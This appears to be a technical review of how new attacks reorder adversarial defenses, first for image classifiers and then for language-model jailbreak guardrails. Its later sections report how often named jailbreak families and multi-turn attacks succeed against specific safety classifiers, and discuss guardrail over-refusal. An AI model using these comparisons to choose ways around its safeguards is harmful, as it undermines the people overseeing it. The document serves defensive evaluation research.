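For linear features and Lp attacks, the function exists and is a straight line. The CIFAR-10 budgets determine its slope. Adding L∞ changes of 8/255 to an L2 set of 0.5 can multiply the variation by at most 3.5, and the maximum occurs for a feature that averages the whole picture. Adding the L2 set to the L∞ set can multiply the variation by up to 16, and this maximum occurs for a feature that uses a single value.

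Neural networks aren't linear, so Dai and colleagues measured the relation on 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks for each type of training. A straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation in all four cases they tried. Those cases involved only L∞ and L2, however, so they don't show that a network with low variation under Lp changes will also have low variation under a warp.

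### A regularizer and its costs

The bound suggests training on the seen attack while also keeping the variation over S small. For each training image, Dai and colleagues minimize

max over x′ in S(x) of Loss(x′) + λ × [ max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. For the second term, PGD adjusts two copies of the image at once to push their features apart. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts.

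These are the results for CIFAR-10. Each column with a plus sign shows the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under both the seen attack and the added one, and the last column also includes recolouring.

| Network and training | λ | No attack | Seen attack | + L∞, 12/255 | + L2, 1 | + Warping | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, L2 | 0 | 88.49 | 66.65 | 6.44 | 34.72 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
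| ResNet-18, L2 | 1 | 85.21 | 67.38 | 13.43 | 40.74 | 34.40 | 11.77 |
| ResNet-18, L∞ | 0 | 82.83 | 47.47 | 28.09 | 24.94 | 4.38 | 2.48 |
| ResNet-18, L∞ | 0.5 | 72.91 | 48.84 | 33.69 | 24.38 | 18.62 | 12.59 |
| WideResNet-28-10, L∞ | 0 | 85.93 | 49.86 | 28.73 | 20.89 | 2.28 | 1.10 |
| WideResNet-28-10, L∞ | 0.7 | 72.73 | 49.94 | 35.11 | 22.30 | 25.33 | 14.72 |
| VGG-16, L∞ | 0 | 79.67 | 44.36 | 26.14 | 30.82 | 7.31 | 4.35 |
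| VGG-16, L∞ | 0.1 | 77.80 | 45.42 | 28.41 | 32.08 | 10.57 | 6.83 |

The regularizer barely affects the score on the seen attack, but it greatly improves the scores on some other attacks. The largest gain is 33.6 points, for the L2-trained ResNet-18 under warping. This is encouraging because the straight-line measurements didn't cover warping.

The regularizer lowers ordinary accuracy by between 2 and 13 points. A network that computed the same features for every image would have zero variation and no gap between attacks, but it would be useless. Dai and colleagues suspect that the regularizer makes the boundaries between classes smoother, so the network can't fit some images well. Computing the extra term also slows training.

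The regularizer can reduce ordinary accuracy more than it improves robustness, as it did on CIFAR-100, where the L∞-trained ResNet-18 lost 6 points of ordinary accuracy and gained 1 point against all the attacks together. It can also improve accuracy against one unseen attack while lowering it against another. When Dai and colleagues added it to perceptual adversarial training at the smaller of two budgets, accuracy under warping rose from 5.8% to 44.9%, while accuracy under L∞ fell from 38.8% to 31.4%.

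The bound is a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls. By the linear calculation above, an L∞-trained network should be more vulnerable to L2 attacks than an L2-trained network is to L∞ attacks. The table shows the opposite, where the L∞-trained ResNet-18 keeps about half of its surviving images when the L2 attack is added, while the L2-trained one keeps only a tenth when the L∞ attack is added. The factor of 16 applies to features that use a single value, and networks trained on photographs probably don't rely on many of those. Dai and colleagues warn that their bounds can be loose and may not predict the loss on an unseen attack well.

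*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* applies the same idea to a network's class scores. Its theorem bounds the gap in robustness between two attacks by how far each attack moves those scores. The regularized L2 training that improved on plain L2 training under all four attacks is based on this bound.

### Do the same images fail under both attacks?

Robustness to one attack may not carry over to another because the two can break different images. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the ImageNet-100 images that L2 attacks could break only partly overlapped with those that warping attacks could break.

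Their accuracy figures give an idea of how partial it is. Their L2-trained ImageNet-100 network correctly classifies 75.3% of ordinary pictures, and between 22.8% (under warping) and 56.6% under each of five attacks (L∞, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring). If every picture it classified correctly under warping was also classified correctly under the other four attacks, its accuracy against all five would be 22.8%. If the attacks succeeded independently on the pictures that the network normally gets right, it would be only about 2.4%. The actual figure is 12.3%, about halfway between the two.

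Some pairs of attacks overlap completely. For all six L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks in the table of regularized models, every image that survives the L∞ attack also survives recolouring, so adding recolouring doesn't change their worst-case scores. Warping, however, fools the three networks trained without the regularizer on at least 75% of the images that survive the L∞ attack, and two of them on more than 90%.

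Training on both attacks can also make a network robust to each of them on mostly the same images. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worse of an L∞ and an L1 attack for each image, it correctly classified 65.7% of images under the L∞ attack, 62.5% under the L1 attack and 61.1% under both. They take this as a hint that some images are easier to classify robustly whatever the attack.

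A model that withstands two attacks separately may still fail against a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker use part of the allowed distortion on one kind of change and the rest on another. For a linear classifier, mixing two Lp attacks gives the attacker no advantage, because the mixture's effect on the score is a weighted average of the two separate effects and can't exceed the larger one. Neural networks behaved much the same way when L∞ and L1 attacks were mixed, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 falling only from 61.1% to 58.0%. But mixing L∞ changes with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

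### When should two attacks rank defenses alike?

These accounts predict close agreement between two attacks that threaten the same features. The clearest case is a larger budget in the same norm, where OODRobustBench found a nearly perfect linear fit. Recolouring should also mostly preserve the order of L∞-trained networks. If recolouring only breaks images that the L∞ attack already breaks, as in the six networks above, adding it can't change a worst-case ranking.

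Rankings should also agree when the defenses differ greatly in overall quality. Images that are easy under any attack give a better network an advantage everywhere, and a weak defense has room to improve against several attacks at once. This is compatible with Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, which only limits the sum of a defense's accuracies under L∞ and L1. In their model, defenses well below the limit can rank in the same order under both attacks, but among defenses at the limit, whichever does better under L∞ must do worse under L1, so their rank correlation would be −1. Something similar may have happened in the earlier ImageNet-UA, where scores on unseen attacks first rose with the L∞ score and then fell as the L∞ training budget increased.

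Rankings on the seen attack should agree poorly with rankings on all the attacks when defenses have similar seen scores but use different features. Dai and colleagues trained two WideResNets, one with a regularizer and one without. Their scores on the seen attack differ by less than a tenth of a point, but the one with the regularizer classifies 14.7% of images correctly under every attack, compared with 1.1% for the other. The seen scores are too close to choose between the models, and the less robust one has higher accuracy on unattacked images.

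The three L∞-trained networks without the regularizer rank in the order WideResNet, ResNet-18, VGG-16 on the seen attack. Adding L∞ changes of 12/255 to the evaluation preserves this order, while adding either the L2 attack or warping reverses it. Three networks would end up in reverse order by chance one time in six, so this is only an illustration, but the reversals occur where one would expect them from the geometry.

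## How much of a reordering comes from the measurement?

Two defenses can swap ranks under a new attack even if neither resists it better than the other. The evaluator may have tested at a budget near the point where the order changes, run an attack that works poorly against one defense, or included one unusual attack that determines the average. Close scores can also swap by chance. In OODRobustBench's table of 20 L∞-trained models, 33 of the 37 reversals involve either a gap of less than one point or one of three models whose high scores on unseen attacks need further testing.

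### Robustness curves that cross

A robustness curve shows how a defense's accuracy falls as the attack's budget, ε, grows. If two curves cross, the order of the defenses depends on ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) plots these curves for 16 defended and undefended models. On CIFAR-10, TRADES beats standard L∞ training at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but trails it at 0.15 (about 38/255). Both budgets are above the customary 8/255, where TRADES leads by 8.5 points under BIM, an iterative attack much like PGD.

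RSE and Convex also change order below the customary budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Convex is a defense with a provable guarantee for small changes, and RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. On ordinary images, RSE gets 86.1% right and Convex 66.3%. Under BIM, RSE's accuracy falls to 50% at a budget of 0.018 and Convex's at 0.016, so RSE still leads there. By 8/255, Convex leads by 34.3% to 23.5%. Using the same attack on the same images, an evaluator who reports the median distortion needed to fool each model would rank RSE higher, while one who reports accuracy at 8/255 would rank Convex higher.

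The budget of the new attack matters too. In the earlier ImageNet-UA, an L2-trained network seemed to resist Elastic well when the warps were small, but large warps showed that its robustness didn't transfer to this attack. The benchmark's designers therefore used a rule to choose six budgets for each attack. The smallest candidate is the largest budget at which a network trained on that attack stays within 3 points of the 87% it would score on ordinary images. The largest candidate is the first budget that lowers such a network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. From this range, the designers picked the six budgets whose reference accuracies were closest to those for L∞.

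Averaging over attack budgets gives a single ranking but hides any budget at which two defenses swap places. Reporting the range of budgets over which each defense leads is more informative, because readers can then check whether the realistic budgets all fall on one side of the swap.

### Attacks that fail on one defense

Dong and colleagues also found that the order of defenses can change with the number of attack steps at a fixed budget. This differs from crossing curves because the true robust accuracies stay the same, so at least one measured score must have been too high.

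Their results for CIFAR-10 show how large this error can be. Every attack in this table searches the same L∞ set, with a budget of 8/255:

| Defense | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | NES | NATTACK | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 60.9 | 56.8 | 60.6 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Standard L∞ training | 56.0 | 48.3 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| Convex | 36.6 | 34.3 | 32.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 32.9 |
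| RSE | 29.0 | 23.5 | 35.9 | 79.7 | 48.6 | 23.5 |
| ADP | 56.0 | 12.2 | 28.7 | 12.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The first three attacks use the network's gradients, while NES and NATTACK use only its output probabilities. NES estimates the gradient from those probabilities, and NATTACK uses them to learn a distribution of input changes that are likely to cause a misclassification.

RSE ranks first of the five under NES but fourth under BIM. Dong and colleagues think RSE's random predictions make NES's gradient estimates useless. The NES score overstates RSE's robustness by at least 56 points, because BIM finds successful changes within the same budget for all but 23.5% of the images.

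ADP trains several networks to make diverse predictions and combines them. It ties with standard L∞ training under the single-step FGSM attack but scores 36 points lower under BIM. NATTACK, which has no access to the gradients, cuts ADP's accuracy further, from 12.2% to 2.4%. An attacker with full access to a network can do anything that an attacker without it can, so if the less informed attack does better, the gradient-based search missed adversarial examples that it could have found. This is a standard warning sign of gradient masking.

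Even the same attack can vary greatly in strength depending on who programmed it. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 Lp attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For every image they took the smallest successful change that any implementation had found. These changes define a best-known robustness curve, and an attack's optimality measures how close it comes to that curve:

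optimality = (area between ordinary accuracy and the attack's curve) / (area between ordinary accuracy and the best-known curve)

Both areas extend only to the budget where the best-known curve reaches zero. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best-known result on every image and 0% if it never succeeds within that budget.

For L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD, the improved PGD used in AutoAttack, scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. The ART version made five random starts at each budget instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2% for L2 and 39.1% for L∞, compared with 95.9% and 97% for a version in the AdvLib library that used a different loss by default.

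These figures don't directly measure errors in a ranking, because an attack that is equally weak against every defense could leave their order intact, and because Cinà and colleagues averaged optimality over several models. They tested only Lp attacks, so their results aren't evidence of how well warping or perceptual attacks are usually implemented. But no attack reached 100% optimality, which supports their advice to combine several.

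Each attack was also tested with no limit on the distortion. A working attack should then succeed on every image, but one L1 implementation succeeded on only 38%. This test takes little compute and doesn't require a stronger attack for comparison.

### Are the high scores of HE and AS real?

The largest rise in OODRobustBench may have a similar cause. HE, which classifies images by angle, averages 46.2 on the six unseen attacks, and AS (adaptive smoothing) averages 46.7. The other 18 models in the table score between 24.8 and 37.0.

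Most of HE's advantage must come from the four non-Lp attacks. Li and colleagues report that a network with a seen score of 49.4 averaged 45.5 on the two unseen Lp attacks. With the fitted slope of 0.66, HE's seen score of 53.8 corresponds to an average of about 48 on those two, which leaves an average of about 45 on the other four. By the same calculation, an ordinary adversarially trained network with the same architecture and a seen score of 53.5 averages only about 18 on those four. AS averages an estimated 41 or so on them, compared with 24 for the model that ranks just above it on the seen attack.

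Li and colleagues checked MM5, their Lp attack, against AutoAttack, so HE's L∞ score is fairly reliable. That check doesn't cover the non-Lp attacks, which ran for a fixed 40 or 100 steps on every CIFAR-10 model. They describe HE and AS as promising, but say they did not investigate individual methods in detail or explain the outliers.

Gradient masking is therefore only a hypothesis for both defenses, but there are plausible ways it could happen. HE scores each class by the cosine of an angle, which lies between −1 and 1. If an attack receives these cosines directly, the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, can never assign the true class more than

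e / (e + 9/e) ≈ 45%

when there are ten classes. An attack that uses the cross-entropy loss would then push towards all nine wrong classes at once instead of concentrating on the easiest. An attack that subtracts a penalty for distortion from its loss could also be too cautious, because small scores make the penalty relatively large.

*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020), which introduced HE, uses a scaling constant during training and also applies HE when generating the training attacks. An evaluator could test for a scaling problem by multiplying all the scores by a positive constant before running the attack. This changes none of the network's decisions, so any change in accuracy under attack would come from a flaw in the attack.

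AS raises a different concern because it combines two networks. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) tested other ensembles that average their networks' softmax probabilities. When a network is very confident, the softmax can make the gradient vanish, as in the PGD failures that led to AutoAttack. To rule this out, the paper removed the softmax and attacked the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score, doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. This procedure could be adapted to AS.

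Two other models provide circumstantial evidence. MM5 was weaker than AutoAttack on two public models, one by Xu and colleagues and one trained with MMA, a method designed to move the decision boundary away from each image. Both methods also do unusually well on the unseen attacks. Xu and colleagues' model ranks third in the table, and an MMA network averages 35.1, compared with 21.8 for an ordinary adversarially trained network whose score on seen attacks is 3 points lower. Networks that are hard for a fast Lp attack to optimize against may also be hard for the non-Lp attacks.

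There is also an argument that the high scores reflect real robustness. Larger margins could protect a network against many kinds of change, and a score of 46 is possible, since perceptual adversarial training with variation regularization averages 47.8 on the same six attacks, although two of those attacks search the kind of perceptual set it trained on. An adaptive attack designed around HE's angles or AS's two networks would give much stronger evidence than either argument. Such an attack would have to lower HE's average on the non-Lp attacks by about 27 points to bring it level with the ordinary network of the same architecture.

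### Leaving out one attack at a time

Reliable scores can still produce a fragile reversal if one attack decides the average. In the later ImageNet-UA, the L2-trained ResNet-50 beats the L∞-trained one on UA2, the mean accuracy over eight attacks, by 13.9 to 10.0. Kaufmann and colleagues publish the accuracy under each attack:

| Attack | L2-trained | L∞-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 39.7 | 6.9 | +32.8 |
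| Pixel | 9.7 | 5.2 | +4.5 |
| Gabor | 2.5 | 1.2 | +1.3 |
| Elastic | 11.9 | 11.8 | +0.1 |
| Snow | 15.4 | 15.6 | −0.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Glitch | 12.2 | 14.4 | −2.2 |
| Wood | 19.4 | 23.9 | −4.5 |

Each network leads on four attacks, and the median difference is about zero. Without JPEG, the L∞-trained network is slightly ahead, averaging 72.8/7 = 10.4 against 71.4/7 = 10.2 for the L2-trained one. If any other single attack is left out instead, the L2-trained network stays ahead by at least 3.8 points.

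The same calculation works for other pairs that change places between the L∞ score and UA2:

| Higher on UA2 | Higher on L∞ | UA2 lead | Attacks led | Most influential attack | Lead without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-trained ResNet-50 | L∞-trained ResNet-50 | 3.9 | 4 of 8 | JPEG | −0.2 |
| DINOv2 | L∞-trained ConvNeXt | 5.4 | 5 of 8 | Kaleidoscope | −0.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | L∞-trained ResNet-50 | 9.2 | 6 of 8 | Elastic | 6.7 |

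Without the Kaleidoscope attack, DINOv2 (25.1) falls from first to third, behind the L∞-trained ViT (28.3) and the L∞-trained ConvNeXt (25.2). ConvNeXt-V2-large stays ahead of the ResNet-50 when any single attack is removed. Reversing their order requires removing at least four of the eight attacks (Elastic, Gabor, Kaleidoscope and Wood).

A lead that depends on one attack can still be real. L2 training may help a great deal against JPEG attacks, and a 32.8-point difference is hard to dismiss. But that difference is evidence about JPEG attacks, not about unfamiliar attacks in general. It also doesn't show that all L∞-trained networks are weak against JPEG, since the ConvNeXt scores 39.0 and the ViT 52.6.

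More attacks would make the average less sensitive to any one of them. Kaufmann and colleagues built 19 attacks and chose the eight for diversity and for effectiveness at different model sizes. They set the other eleven aside for tuning defenses and for more complete evaluations. Running those eleven on both ResNet-50 models would test whether the L2-trained network's lead holds, as long as neither model's developers had used them for tuning.

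### Worst-case scores near zero

Ranking by accuracy under the worst attack instead of average accuracy also reverses the order of the two ResNet-50 models. Of the eight attacks, Kaleidoscope is the worst for both, leaving the L∞-trained network with 0.7% accuracy and the L2-trained network with 0.3%. On 10,000 images, that would be 70 correct answers against 30. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but both networks fail more than 99% of the time, so the order has almost no practical meaning.

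Eight of the ten models in the published table have this problem. Their lowest scores are 2.5% or less, and four of them score 0.0%. ConvNeXt-V2-large ranks fourth on UA2 with 19.2, but in the worst case it ties for last with an undefended ResNet-50 because JPEG attacks reduce both to zero. Only DINOv2, at 14.2%, and the L∞-trained ViT, at 8.1%, score clearly higher than the rest. DINOv2 would lose that lead if the comparison included stronger L∞ attacks. MultiRobustBench's worst-case leaderboard has the same weakness.

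Complete failure against one attack can be a valid reason to reject a model, but it doesn't help much in ranking models that all fail. Lower attack budgets can separate these models, and Kaufmann and colleagues define low, medium and high distortion levels. If the worst-case order is the same at the low and medium levels, that order is less likely to result from chance differences between scores near zero.

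### How large a gap can chance produce?

A robust accuracy measured on a finite test set has sampling error. For an accuracy of about 65% on 10,000 images, the 95% interval is roughly ±0.9 points. The uncertainty in the gap between two defenses depends on how often they succeed on different images. Let b be the share of images that only the first defense gets right under attack, and c the share that only the second gets right. The gap is b − c, and with n images

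standard error of the gap = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side. Here are the margins for a one-point gap:

| Test images | Different outcomes on 10% | On 25% | On 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±0.6 | ±1.0 | ±1.3 |
| 5,000 | ±0.9 | ±1.4 | ±1.9 |
| 1,000 | ±2.0 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 |

The last column shows the case where two defenses with accuracies of 66% and 65% succeed independently of each other. On 10,000 images, the interval for their one-point gap would then run from −0.3 to 2.3, so the second defense could be the better one. If they differed on only 10% of images, the interval would run from 0.4 to 1.6. It reaches zero when they differ on about 26% of images. This percentage can't be calculated from the two robust accuracies alone, so an evaluator needs to publish results for individual images or at least the values of b and c.

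On a small test set, a one-point gap is too small to rank two defenses. Dong and colleagues tested on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 from ImageNet. With 1,000 images, even two very similar defenses would need to differ by about 2 points to distinguish the gap from sampling noise.

A reversal between two defenses is real only if the gap between them is real under both attacks. If the defenses were equally robust under both attacks and the sampling errors were unrelated, their order would reverse about half the time by chance. The errors are usually related because evaluators use the same images for both attacks, so chance reversals are probably less frequent than that. Evaluators can account for this by drawing many new test sets at random from the existing images, with repeats allowed, and counting how often the reversal persists.

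### Would a retrained network rank the same?

Testing on more images makes the comparison between two particular networks more precise, but it doesn't show whether the training methods would rank in the same order after retraining with different random starting weights. If each method's score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between two single runs would have a margin of ±1.4 points from retraining alone, even on an unlimited test set. Averaging three runs of each method would reduce the margin to ±0.8 points.

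Results for HAT suggest that the variation can sometimes be much larger. One HAT model collapsed on noisy images, and Li and colleagues suspect that the implementation or the training dynamics caused this. This is only indirect evidence about retraining, because the HAT models differ in more than their random starting weights and the collapse didn't involve a new attack. By contrast, every model they tested that used the data augmentation methods AutoAugment or IDBH showed a similar collapse, so retraining would probably not remove it.

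Measurement noise is less likely to explain the reordering in the earlier ImageNet-UA, where repeated runs varied little and the main reversal involves a gap of about 10 points on the unseen attacks.

### Sorting the reversals in OODRobustBench

The 37 reversals among OODRobustBench's 20 L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models can be checked against these sources of error. For a test set of 10,000 images, one percentage point is a reasonable cut-off for separating real differences from measurement error, although the exact margin depends on the overlap between models.

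| Type of reversal | Number |
|---|---|
| Gap of less than one point on the seen attack or the unseen average | 11 |
| Larger gaps, involving HE | 14 |
| Larger gaps, involving Xu and colleagues' model but not HE | 7 |
| Larger gaps, involving AS but neither of those | 1 |
| All others | 4 |

The 11 close reversals may be due to chance. The next 22 are too large to be explained by sampling error, but they all depend on the three models with the highest unseen scores. Many of these reversals would disappear if masking explained those scores, but they would remain if an adaptive attack confirmed the scores. The remaining four reversals all involve HAT or a model trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong. Their unseen gaps are between 1.3 and 2.4 points.

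Measurement could account for most of the reordering in this table, but the table doesn't show whether it does. The reversals between L∞-trained and L2-trained networks in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests are harder to attribute to measurement, because those tests used AutoAttack and found gaps of 29 and 37 points under L2.

### What a report of a reversal should include

Someone who claims that a new attack reverses two defenses should publish:

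- the robustness curves of both defenses under the old and the new attack, including any budget at which they cross;
- accuracy under each attack as the number of steps doubles, up to the point where it stops falling;
- results from a gradient-free attack on the same set of changes, and from an attack adapted to any unusual component of either defense;
- the score under every individual attack, and the combined order with each attack left out in turn;
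- the order by average and by worst case, with the number of surviving images if the scores are close to zero;
- the number of images that only one of the defenses gets right, with an interval for the gap under both attacks;
- the number of times each defense was trained, and the spread of the results.

Leaving out attacks and counting overlaps require only saved results. Adaptive attacks take the most expertise, and retraining usually takes the most computation, so it makes sense to use them first on the pairs of defenses whose reversal holds up under the first two checks.

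## Do rankings of language-model defenses change in the same way?

A new attack can also reorder language-model defenses. In one comparison of 12 defenses, the top-ranked defense under one attack ties for last under another. But few studies test the same defenses against several kinds of attack, and those that do mostly report success rates, so rank correlations have to be calculated from their tables.

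### What replaces the budget and the label

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Some defenses are safety classifiers, also called guards or guardrails, which block harmful requests or answers. Others add fixed text to the user's prompt, such as a reminder to behave safely. Evaluators usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, so a lower rate means a better defense.

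Attack types for language models are families of prompts, such as role-play, encoded text or optimizer-generated strings. They have no counterpart to an Lp budget, because no norm measures how far a role-play prompt is from the plain request inside it. Evaluators can limit the number of attempts instead, and that limit greatly affects the results. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open model, without using any attack. Vicuna gave a harmful answer at least once to 58% of them within 5 attempts, 83% within 15 and 98% within 80.

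Attack success is also harder to define for language models. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the predicted class differs from the label, but for text a grader, usually another language model, has to judge whether the answer is harmful. A language model that refuses every request also has an attack success rate of zero. An image classifier can't score well by giving the same response to every input, because giving every CIFAR-10 picture the same label would get 90% of them wrong.

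*HarmBench* (2024) was an early attempt to standardize such tests, because earlier papers had used evaluation methods too different to compare. Niloy and Rahaman's *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that it covers 510 harmful behaviours, 18 attack methods and 33 models and defenses. It also includes a trained grader that agrees with human judgments about as well as GPT-4 does, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026).

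### Twelve defenses under five attacks

Luo and Han tested each of 12 defenses on its own against five attacks from four families. DSN and Adaptive belong to the family of prompts optimized on another model, Refusal to answer-style instructions, SeqBreak to disguise templates, and ReNeLLM to prompts written by a language model. An attack had 15, 15, 5, 36 and 80 attempts per request respectively, and one success was enough. These are the success rates on Vicuna, in percent:

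| Defense | DSN | Adaptive | Refusal | SeqBreak | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 91 |
| Perplexity filter | 1 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 94 |
| Prompt Guard | 60 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 94 |
| WildGuard, reads the request | 3 | 0 | 2 | 23 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-safeguard | 18 | 18 | 17 | 26 | 62 |
| Self-reminder | 59 | 100 | 82 | 96 | 92 |
| In-context defense | 68 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 97 |
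| RPO | 89 | 100 | 93 | 99 | 96 |
| DPP | 93 | 100 | 92 | 99 | 95 |
| Llama Guard | 13 | 6 | 4 | 97 | 39 |
| WildGuard, also reads the answer | 14 | 24 | 9 | 65 | 38 |
| XGuard | 81 | 46 | 52 | 100 | 91 |
| GuardReasoner | 14 | 12 | 6 | 90 | 42 |

The perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. It ranks first under DSN but ties for last under Adaptive. Prompt Guard, a small classifier, rises from eighth under DSN to a tie for first under Adaptive. Rho between the two rankings is 0.45, even though Luo and Han put the attacks in the same family. Leaving out the perplexity filter raises rho to about 0.72.

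Across the ten pairs of attacks, rho ranges from 0.35 (DSN and SeqBreak) to 0.96 (Adaptive and Refusal), with a median of about 0.63. Much of that agreement comes from the gap between the better classifiers and the four defenses that add text to the prompt, which do badly against nearly every attack. Among the seven trained safety classifiers, rho between Adaptive and ReNeLLM is −0.16, compared with 0.64 for all 12 defenses. This resembles the restriction of range in OODRobustBench, where rankings agreed less among the leading models than across the full list.

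The perplexity filter would rank first on a leaderboard that used only DSN, but it ranks eighth on an average over the five attacks. WildGuard applied to the request has both the lowest average rate, 17.6%, and the lowest worst-case rate, 60%, so it ranks first on either measure.

WildGuard also allows a controlled comparison because the same classifier is used in two positions. When it reads only the request, SeqBreak succeeds 23% of the time and ReNeLLM 60%. When it also reads the answer, the rates are 65% and 38%. The same reversal occurs on GPT-3.5, where the gaps are 34 and 37 points. A classifier that reads the answer can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking request, which may explain why ReNeLLM succeeds less often. It's less clear why the same arrangement does so much worse against SeqBreak.

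The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking, as ε can for image defenses. With three attempts per request, SeqBreak succeeds 24.8% of the time against Prompt Guard and 15.5% against WildGuard, which checks the model's answers. With 36 attempts, the rates rise to 57% and 65%. Prompt Guard probably classifies a repeated prompt the same way each time, while Vicuna's answers vary, so each repetition is another chance for WildGuard to miss a harmful one.

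### Thirteen guardrail configurations under nine attacks

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found the same pattern with a larger version of Vicuna and a different selection of defenses. They ran nine attacks against 13 configurations of nine guardrails. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. GCG prompts contain unreadable text, AutoDAN prompts are readable, and DrAttack belongs to a family that disguises the request. Each of the three attacks used 100 requests:

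| Guardrail | GCG | AutoDAN | DrAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 66 | 78 |
| Perplexity filter | 3 | 66 | 78 |
| Prompt Guard | 2 | 24 | 77 |
| SelfDefend, intent version | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner, reads the request | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| GuardReasoner, also reads the answer | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Among the 13 configurations, Prompt Guard falls from third under GCG to seventh under AutoDAN and eleventh under DrAttack. SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to check the request, rises from a tie for seventh under GCG to first under DrAttack. Rho is 0.67 between GCG and AutoDAN, 0.75 between AutoDAN and DrAttack, and 0.32 between GCG and DrAttack. Without the perplexity filter and Prompt Guard, rho between GCG and DrAttack rises to 0.72.

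In both studies, then, the lowest correlations come largely from defenses that detect some attacks and barely respond to others. The two GuardReasoner configurations stay in the top five under all three attacks. But with only 100 requests, the order of defenses with attack success rates between 0% and 4% is mostly noise.

X-Teaming, an attack that runs over several turns of conversation, succeeds between 90% and 99% of the time against all 13 configurations. On Llama-3, a better-protected model, AutoDAN succeeds only 2% of the time even without a guardrail, which leaves almost no room for a guardrail to improve the result. Neither set of scores can rank the defenses reliably.

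### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal may explain part of the largest disagreement in these studies. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared accuracy on 1,300 public prompts with accuracy on 145 new ones, many of them framed as business or research requests. Young publishes both scores for nine guardrails:

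| Guardrail | Public | New | All harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 82.0 | 91.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 78.0 | 91.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 77.1 | 88.0 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 44.8 | 89.8 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 57.6 | 64.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 32.2 | 95.9 |
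| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 65.7 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21.8 | 97.3 |

Rho between the public and new scores is only 0.10, but much of this apparent reordering comes from differences in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Of the 1,300 public prompts, 500 are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so the public score gives much more credit for letting requests through. Ranking the guardrails by their accuracy on all harmful prompts instead raises rho with the new scores to 0.60, although this figure is slightly inflated because one in seven of those harmful prompts is new.

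The two leaders on the new prompts, LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, are also the least accurate on harmless ones. Subtracting each guardrail's error rate on harmless prompts from its new score moves them to eighth and seventh. This penalizes the Granite model too much, because its error rate includes mistakes other than wrongly refusing harmless prompts, which it did 25.7% of the time. Even so, the two models plausibly lead because they block more prompts of every kind. Young, who wrote the new prompts, puts the margin of error on them at about 8 points, so the order of several closely ranked guardrails is uncertain.

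Wang and colleagues also measured false positives and included them in a combined score, along with delay and memory use. On Llama-3, GuardReasoner reading only the request has the lowest average attack success but ranks last of the 13 on the combined score. Delay and memory use explain part of its lower rank. If only the attack-success and false-positive scores are averaged, it ranks fourth, behind Prompt Guard and the versions of GuardReasoner and WildGuard that also read the answer.

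### When the grader changes the order

A grader can be wrong quite often without changing a ranking. Let t be the true success rate against a defense, s the share of real successes that the grader recognizes, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then

measured rate = f + t(s − f)

If s and f are the same for every defense and s is larger than f, a higher true rate always gives a higher measured rate. The order can reverse if s or f differs between defenses. Suppose the true rates are 10% for defense A and 14% for defense B, and s is 90% for both. If f is 10% for A and 2% for B, the measured rates are 18.0% and 14.3%, so A looks worse.

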